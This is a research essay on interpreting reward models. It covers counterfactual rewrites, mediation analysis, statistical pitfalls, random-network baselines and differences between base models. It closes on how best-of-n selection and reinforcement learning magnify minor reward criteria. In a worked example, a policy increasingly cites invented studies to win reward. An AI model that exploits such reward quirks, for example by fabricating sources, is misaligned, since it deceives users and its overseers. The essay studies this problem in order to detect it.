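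In one pair, the same model correctly preferred a response that declined to discuss betting on dog fights, but unexpectedly gave that response a higher reward after GPT-4o edited it to be disrespectful to the user. Jiang and colleagues found a similar preference for disrespectful edits in two 8-billion-parameter reward models.

The reversal rate depends on how close the original scores were. An edit that lowers the preferred response's reward by 1 reverses the preference if the difference was 0.5, but not if it was 2. A model can therefore seem more sensitive to every attribute just because its reward differences are small. *DynaCF* (2026) partly avoids this by also recording how far each edit moves the reward difference. Jiang and colleagues also compare edited responses with originals, so the side effects of editing don't cancel as they can in RATE.

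Both methods need a list of attributes to test. *RewardExplainer* (2026) tries to extend the list by training a model to suggest reasons for a preference and improving its suggestions with feedback from edited responses.

### Rewriting with a component held fixed

None of these methods looks inside the network. To find out whether a component carries the effect of length, a researcher can combine them with an intervention:

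1. Rewrite a large set of responses twice, as in RATE, and measure the effect of length on the reward.
2. Score the same rewrites again with the suspected component held at one constant value, and measure the effect of length again.
3. Do both for a second attribute, such as correctness.
4. Repeat with random sets of components of the same size, from the same layers.

The component has the same value for every text, so the researcher doesn't have to match up token positions. Patching does require this matching, which is why it needs minimal pairs. As an example of the fourth step, *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), a study of language models, compared its chosen attention heads with random heads from the same band of layers.

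Here is an invented set of results, in points of reward.

| Held fixed | Effect of length | Effect of correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Suspected component | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Random set, on average | 1.1 | 1.9 |

Holding the suspected component fixed removes 0.9 of the 1.2 points, or 75% of the effect of length, compared with 8% for the random set. Researchers who study mediation call this percentage the share mediated, meaning the share of an effect that passes through an intermediate variable. The effect of correctness doesn't change, so the component isn't a general signal of quality, and the intervention hasn't simply shrunk all the rewards. Shrinking them by 75% would have lowered the effect of correctness to 0.5.

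These results would justify saying that the component carries most of the reward model's response to length. But if GPT-4o tends to add bullet points when it lengthens a response and remove them when it shortens one, the component might be responding to bullet points instead of length. A third set of rewrites that changed only the bullet points would test this.

### What a share of 75% can hide

The share mediated can depend on the value at which the researcher holds the component. Let L be 1 for a long response and 0 for a short one, and let m be the component's activity, which is normally equal to L. Suppose that

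reward = 0.2 L + 0.4 m + 0.6 L m

The last term is an interaction, because the component has a larger effect on the reward when the response is long.

| Component | Reward, long | Reward, short | Effect of length | Share mediated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free to vary | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | – |
| Held at 0, as on short responses | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 83% |
| Held at 1, as on long responses | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 33% |

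Both percentages are correct. The 0.6 points from the interaction require both the length and the component, and nothing in the model assigns them to either. *When Reconstruction Is Not Enough* (2026), which concerns medical treatments, defines the direct and indirect effects so that they add up to the total. It measures the indirect effect with the treatment present and the direct effect with the intermediate variable at its untreated level. In the example, that gives an indirect effect of 1.0 and a direct effect of 0.2. Reversing both conditions gives 0.4 and 0.8, which also add up to 1.2.

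When two components are redundant, the share of an effect attributed to each can depend on the value at which it is held. Suppose both are active on long responses, and the reward rises by 1.2 if either is active. If the first is held at 0, the second still adds the full 1.2, so the first's share of the length effect is 0%. If the first is held at 1, long and short responses both get the extra 1.2, so the length effect disappears and the first's share is 100%. The same is true of the second component, so the two shares add up to either 0% or 200%. Holding both at 0 together removes the whole effect, which shows that the pair produces it.

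A single component's share can also exceed 100%. If a component adds 1.5 points for length and the rest of the network subtracts 0.3, the total effect is 1.2 and the share is 1.5 / 1.2, or 125%. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an education study, notes that opposing effects or sampling noise can cause this. Noise is a particular problem when the total effect is small, as it may be for length in some leading reward models. It is therefore safer to report effects in points of reward, measured with the component held at its typical value for short responses and then for long ones.

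### How close have studies of reward models come?

No published study seems to have run this whole design on a reward model. In April 2026, Nadaf described research on the internal mechanisms of reward models as almost non-existent. Two other studies from 2026 include large parts of the design.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had a language model write three answers to each of a set of school maths problems: a correct one, an incorrect one, and a verbose version of the correct one that was nearly three times as long. They averaged the difference between the reward model's final states for verbose and concise answers to get a length direction. They then removed this direction from the final state before the model computed the reward. The table shows how often five reward models preferred the correct answer to the incorrect one.

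| Reward model | Concise, before → after | Verbose, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |

Before the intervention, the older DeBERTa model strongly favoured verbose answers, while the four newer models penalised them. Removing the direction closed most of the gap between verbose and concise answers in every model except Skywork-Llama-8B. In the newer models, accuracy on concise answers changed by less than a point, so the direction contained little of the information they use to score correctness. This can't be tested in DeBERTa, because its accuracy on concise answers was already at chance.

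The results are weaker evidence that the direction represents length. In a model with a linear reward layer, removing the average difference between two sets of final states equalizes their average rewards, whatever the sets have in common. Accuracy can still differ, because it also depends on how the rewards vary from question to question. The direction therefore includes every habit of the rewriter, and Fein and colleagues used only single rewrites. The direction also comes from the last state in the network, so it doesn't show which earlier component measured the length.

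They tested uncertainty with a cleaner edit, adding the same short phrase to the start of each answer to say that the speaker was not entirely sure. When the correct answer had the phrase, the models preferred it to a plain incorrect answer about 23 percentage points less often. Removing an uncertainty direction nearly eliminated that penalty on average. A similar intervention failed for agreement with the user. It couldn't reduce the reward for agreeing with wrong suggestions without also reducing the reward for agreeing with right ones or causing other problems, which suggests that the direction also carried useful information.

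In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) checked more carefully what their directions represent. They trained an autoencoder with one coordinate reserved for each of seven attributes, including length, confidence and flattery. Each coordinate had to track natural differences in its attribute between responses and, for most attributes, move the right way when a rewrite increased or decreased the attribute. A separate coordinate absorbed changes common to all the rewrites, which serves a similar purpose to the double rewrite.

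Training needed both the natural differences and the rewrites. Without the natural differences, the average correlation between a coordinate and its attribute fell from 0.55 to 0.17. Without the rewrites, the share of coordinates that moved in the right direction fell from 99% to 75%. Even with both, an average correlation of 0.55 leaves much of the variation in the attributes unexplained.

Liu and colleagues then edited the reward direction to make it less sensitive to each attribute. To decide what to remove, they computed how the final state varies with the coordinate across ordinary responses. This partly brings back the naive estimator's problem. If long responses in the data are also more detailed, the edit for length will remove some of the reward for detail.

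The edits raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points. The largest gain was on pairs in which people had always preferred the shorter response. Average accuracy there started at 33%, so random noise would also have raised it towards 50%. Noise can't explain the result for one model, InternLM2-7B, which rose from 51% to 70%. But an edit that made the model penalise length would also raise accuracy on these pairs, so the gain doesn't show whether the edit removed the effect of length or reversed it.

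Training policies provides better evidence. A Qwen3-4B policy wrote 274 words on average before training, 331 after training against an unedited reward model, and 285 after training against the edited version. The judge, another language model, rated the last policy's quality slightly higher than that of the other two. The edit therefore weakened something that had been making responses longer, though several attributes may have contributed.

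Neither study reports using double rewrites to measure how much each attribute changes the reward before and after holding an internal component fixed. The rewriting would be cheap. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice, and a researcher could reuse the same rewrites for every component and every random set.

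## How far does a finding about one set of responses reach?

Even a careful experiment on a reward model covers a limited set of responses and usually a single trained network, so its result may not hold for other responses or other reward models. It may also stop holding once a policy trains against the reward, because the policy then produces responses unlike any the researcher tested.

### One pair or an average

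Neuropsychologists have argued since the 1980s about whether to study single patients or groups. Alfonso Caramazza held that only single cases support valid inferences about normal cognition. No two brain injuries are identical, so an average over patients mixes systems damaged in different ways. *Understanding the mind-brain relationship through focal neurodegenerative pathology* notes that, in the worst case, the mean describes none of the patients.

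Critics thought this ruled out too much. Robertson and colleagues (1993), in *Cognitive Neuropsychology Is More Than Single-Case Studies*, argued that group designs are the best way to study whether the mind has separate modules. Zurif, Gardner and Brownell (1989), in *The case against the case against group studies*, thought it unprofitable to choose between studying one patient and studying many. Others defend averaging on practical grounds. After allowing for age and earlier IQ, *The impact of different aetiologies on the cognitive performance of frontal patients* found no significant differences between patients whose frontal damage had different causes, and concluded that grouping them was justified.

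Nickels, Howard and Best (2012) argue in *On the use of Different Methodologies in Cognitive Neuropsychology* that the right method depends on the claim. In one of their examples, Crisp and Lambon Ralph had studied people who struggle to read invented words after brain damage. They found that the worse these people were at handling speech sounds, the worse they read invented words, and concluded that the first problem causes the second. But a patient known as HB read invented words normally despite a severe impairment with speech sounds. If HB's results are sound, this one case refutes the claim that impaired handling of speech sounds always impairs the reading of invented words, but no single case can test a claim about a correlation across patients.

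A single preference pair can likewise refute the claim that a reward model never responds to length, if the two responses differ only in length and receive different rewards. One pair can also show that an effect is possible, but not that it is common or usually has the same sign. *Category-selective deficits are the exception and not the rule* makes the corresponding point about patients in its title, which summarises a series of 64 people with damage to one part of the visual system.

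A component can change the reward on every pair and still have an average effect of zero, for example if it raises the reward by 1 on half of the pairs and lowers it by 1 on the other half.

The comparison with patients fails in two ways. Nickels and colleagues insist that a surprising case must replicate, since a patient may have had a bad day. A reward model gives the same response the same score every time, so the main worry is a bad edit. Caramazza objected to averaging over different damaged brains, but a typical experiment runs all its responses through one network. Averaging over responses is more like testing one patient on many items, while the equivalent of a group study would be averaging over several reward models.

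### Three pairs against 300

Suppose lengthening a response raises its reward by 0.5 points on average across a sample of response pairs, with a standard deviation of 1. The uncertainty of that average is its standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of pairs.

| Pairs | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | −1.98 to 2.98 |
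| 30 | 0.18 | 0.13 to 0.87 |
| 300 | 0.06 | 0.39 to 0.61 |

With three pairs, the data are compatible with either a large penalty or a large bonus for length. The interval is about 22 times as wide as with 300 pairs, rather than 10, because three pairs also give a poor estimate of the standard deviation.

Nadaf says the cleanest contrast between his two reward models is that Skywork penalised confident wording (d = −2.08) while ArmoRM rewarded it (d = 2.40). Each figure comes from two pairs, so its 95% interval extends about nine standard deviations either side of the estimate. The contrast may be real, but two pairs are too few to establish the sign of either effect.

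His software also includes a detector for kinds of misalignment that rise and fall together, such as deception and sabotage, which correlates their scores across one to three test items each. With two items, the correlation is exactly 1 or −1 unless one of the scores doesn't vary, because two points always lie on a straight line. With three items, unrelated scores correlate beyond ±0.9 about 29% of the time. Skywork received a systemic-risk score of 1.00, but Nadaf puts no weight on it.

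A narrow interval still applies only to responses like those in the sample. Crisp and Lambon Ralph had chosen people with reading problems, so their study could not have included a patient like HB. Nickels and colleagues recommend choosing people by the supposed cause instead. Studies of reward models can have the same problem. The two researchers who ablated features one at a time in 2024 looked for them in the pairs with the largest reward differences, just over 1% of the dataset. The features that matter in those pairs may matter less in close comparisons. ArmoRM's labelled outputs likewise did well on one dataset and badly on another.

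### A dead salmon in the scanner

Researchers who search thousands of components for an effect will find some by chance. Bennett, Baird and colleagues demonstrated this in *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*. They put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations, and asked it which emotion each person was feeling. They tested each voxel, a small volume of the scan, for a difference between photographs and rest. At a threshold of p < 0.001, with no correction for the number of tests, they found an active cluster in the salmon's brain cavity and another in its spinal column. With either of two standard corrections, no active voxels remained, even at lenient thresholds.

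A typical brain scan has about 130,000 voxels, so a threshold of p < 0.001 would produce about 130 false positives in pure noise. Yet Bennett and colleagues found that about a quarter of the relevant articles in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 reported results without correcting for multiple comparisons.

In a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features, the same threshold would produce about 16 false positives. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which turns 0.05 into about 0.000003. Bennett and colleagues also warn of an error that no such correction removes. If a researcher picks the features with the largest effects and reports those effects from the same data, the figures will be too high, because the features were chosen partly by luck. Measuring the chosen features on a second set of pairs avoids this.

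### Networks that have learned nothing

Some false positives survive any correction because the effect is real but has nothing to do with what the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a test for these. The researcher repeats the whole analysis on B copies of the network with random weights and computes

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

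If 4 of 100 random copies match the trained network, p is 5 / 101, or about 0.05.

The paper applied this to probes on BERT, the language model from the deletion experiments. A probe for whether a film review is positive did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained BERT from 100 random ones at any layer. Words such as "awful" reveal the answer, and a random network passes much of that information along. Probes for parts of speech beat the random networks only in the middle layers.

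A third experiment, on the small model Pythia-160m, kept the learned word encodings and randomised only the layers above them. A probe on the encodings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the locations of named places, and a probe after the random layers explained about 38%. A probe on the trained model's final layers did clearly better than the one after the random layers, so the trained layers had learned something about geography, but far less than you would conclude from comparing the probe with guessing.

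Labelled features can also come from untrained networks. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of them. A language model then described each feature and used the description to predict where the feature would be active. In many settings, the predictions were about as accurate for the random networks as for the trained ones. But features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens at every depth, while those from trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers. A convincing label therefore doesn't show that training produced the feature. It is better evidence of training if the feature responds to the same idea in many different words.

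For a reward model, fully random weights are a weak baseline. A probe for correctness could beat them by using what the backbone learned about arithmetic before preference training. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) used a more suitable baseline for image classifiers, a network trained on shuffled labels. With preference data, a researcher would randomly label one response in each pair as better, then train a reward model on those labels. Any finding that also appears in that model can't be about people's preferences.

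A baseline that takes less compute keeps the trained backbone and replaces the reward direction with a random one of the same length. In Nadaf's attributions, the last MLP was among the largest contributors on nearly every pair. If that MLP also ranks highly for random directions, its rank reflects the size of its output and not what the model rewards.

### Another seed, another base model

Retraining can also show whether a component's role depends on the preference data or on one training run.

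The smallest change is a new random seed, which alters the order of the training pairs and the starting weights of the reward layer. The retrained model still starts from the same backbone as the original, so the researcher can compare them component by component. If ablating the same attention head removes the effect of length in all five of five runs, the finding is about the base model and the data. If a different head is responsible each time, length may still be a criterion in every run, but the claim about the head applies to only one network. In Tanwar and Atanasova's models, the effects of replacing neurons with their means varied greatly between runs.

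Changing the base model is more drastic, because neuron 812 in one base model has no counterpart in another. Only the criteria can be compared directly, and these may differ too. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score words as answers. The Llama models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma models did, and words about relationships, such as "friends", lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. In an earlier study, two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preferences, gave their highest scores to "Freedom" (Llama) and variations of "Love" (Gemma).

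The difference was already present in the language models. When a policy trains against a reward, its probabilities become the starting model's probabilities times e^(r/β), rescaled. Christian and colleagues ran this formula backwards. They treated Llama as if it were Gemma after such training and solved for the reward:

r = β × log(Llama's probability / Gemma's probability) + constant

They then weighted the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities to keep words that neither model would use from dominating. In all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love".

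They trained reward models on both bases with identical data and settings to see whether preference data would remove the difference. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models built on a third base, Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs. Two existing models trained on over 630,000 pairs also kept a large gap, though their training method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text.

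Christian and colleagues used fixed seeds, so their runs don't show how much two reward models built on the same base model would differ by chance. Their results agree with those from ten public models, so chance is unlikely to explain the direction of the gap. They also tested mostly one-word answers, and the same preferences may matter less in a long response about something else.

Agreement between two reward models is weaker evidence when they share a base. Nadaf compared how the reward difference builds up through the layers of Skywork and ArmoRM, both from the Llama 3 family, and found correlations of 0.81 to 0.85 on a representative pair for each of three kinds of data. Curves that rise towards a final value also tend to correlate strongly. For example, the sequences 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 4, 9, 16 have a correlation of 0.98.

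### How selection magnifies a minor criterion

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n selection, in which the policy generates n responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. Suppose 50% of a policy's responses are correct and get a reward of 1, 49% are wrong and get 0, and 1% are wrong but cite an invented study and get 1.5.

| Responses to choose from | Winner is correct | Winner cites an invented study | Average reward |
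|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 0.52 |
| 4 | 90% | 4% | 0.96 |
| 16 | 85% | 15% | 1.07 |
| 64 | 53% | 47% | 1.24 |
| 256 | 8% | 92% | 1.46 |

The reward keeps rising down the table, while correctness rises and then collapses, a pattern researchers call over-optimisation. On ordinary responses, invented studies account for only 3% of the average reward, and a random test set of 50 responses has a 61% chance of containing no invented studies. A researcher who measured average effects on such a set would accurately report that the model rewards correctness.

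Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. By the formula above, with β = 0.5, about 84% of the trained policy's responses are correct and 5% cite an invented study. Weakening the penalty to β = 0.1 changes these figures to 25% and 75%.

The results from Christian and colleagues also show that a difference can matter much more at the extremes. Averaged over the word lists, the gap between Llama and Gemma reward models was moderate, with a Cohen's d of about 0.4. But among the ten highest-scoring words, the Gemma models had on average five about relationships and none about achievement, while the Llama models had 3.7 and 2.3. The top of the ranking matters because optimisation pushes a policy towards it, although these results are reward scores, not measurements of trained policies.

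OpenAI's creature metaphors and the longer responses in Liu and colleagues' experiment are two cases in which a trained policy did change.

### Predict the attribute, then optimise

If an internal analysis has found what a reward model rewards, it should predict how a policy will change. Nadaf proposes a test of this kind but has not run it. A researcher would deliberately leave one aspect of quality out of a reward model's evaluation, use the software to predict which aspect a policy will neglect, train the policy, and check whether the policy gets worse on that aspect.

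1. Analyse the reward model on ordinary responses and write down which attributes will grow, in what order.
2. Make a second prediction from the scores alone, without looking inside the network.
3. Optimise in stages, first with best-of-n and then with reinforcement learning, and measure the attributes at each stage.
4. Repeat the optimisation with the suspected component held fixed.

The second prediction is necessary because an attribute's correlation with the reward is enough to forecast how it changes in the first steps. Under a strong penalty, the average of any attribute changes by about its covariance with the reward, divided by β, whether or not the attribute is a criterion. If the model rewards only detail and longer responses are more detailed, length will still grow at first, so growth alone doesn't confirm that length is a criterion.

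Later stages are harder to forecast from correlations. In the example with invented studies, the covariance with the reward is 0.24 for correctness and 0.01 for invented studies, so the scores predict that correctness will grow about 25 times as fast. An analysis could predict the reversal if it had found a component, even a rarely active one, that adds 1.5 to the reward for an invented study. Cases where the two predictions disagree are the most informative.

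The forecast also has to account for what the policy writes. If only one response in a million cites an invented study, best-of-256 will almost never find one, so a failed prediction would be little evidence about the reward model. The fourth step checks whether a successful prediction succeeded for the right reason. If invented studies become common in the first run but stay rare when the component is fixed, their reward depended on that component. If they spread just as fast in both runs, the analysis identified the right attribute but the wrong part of the network.
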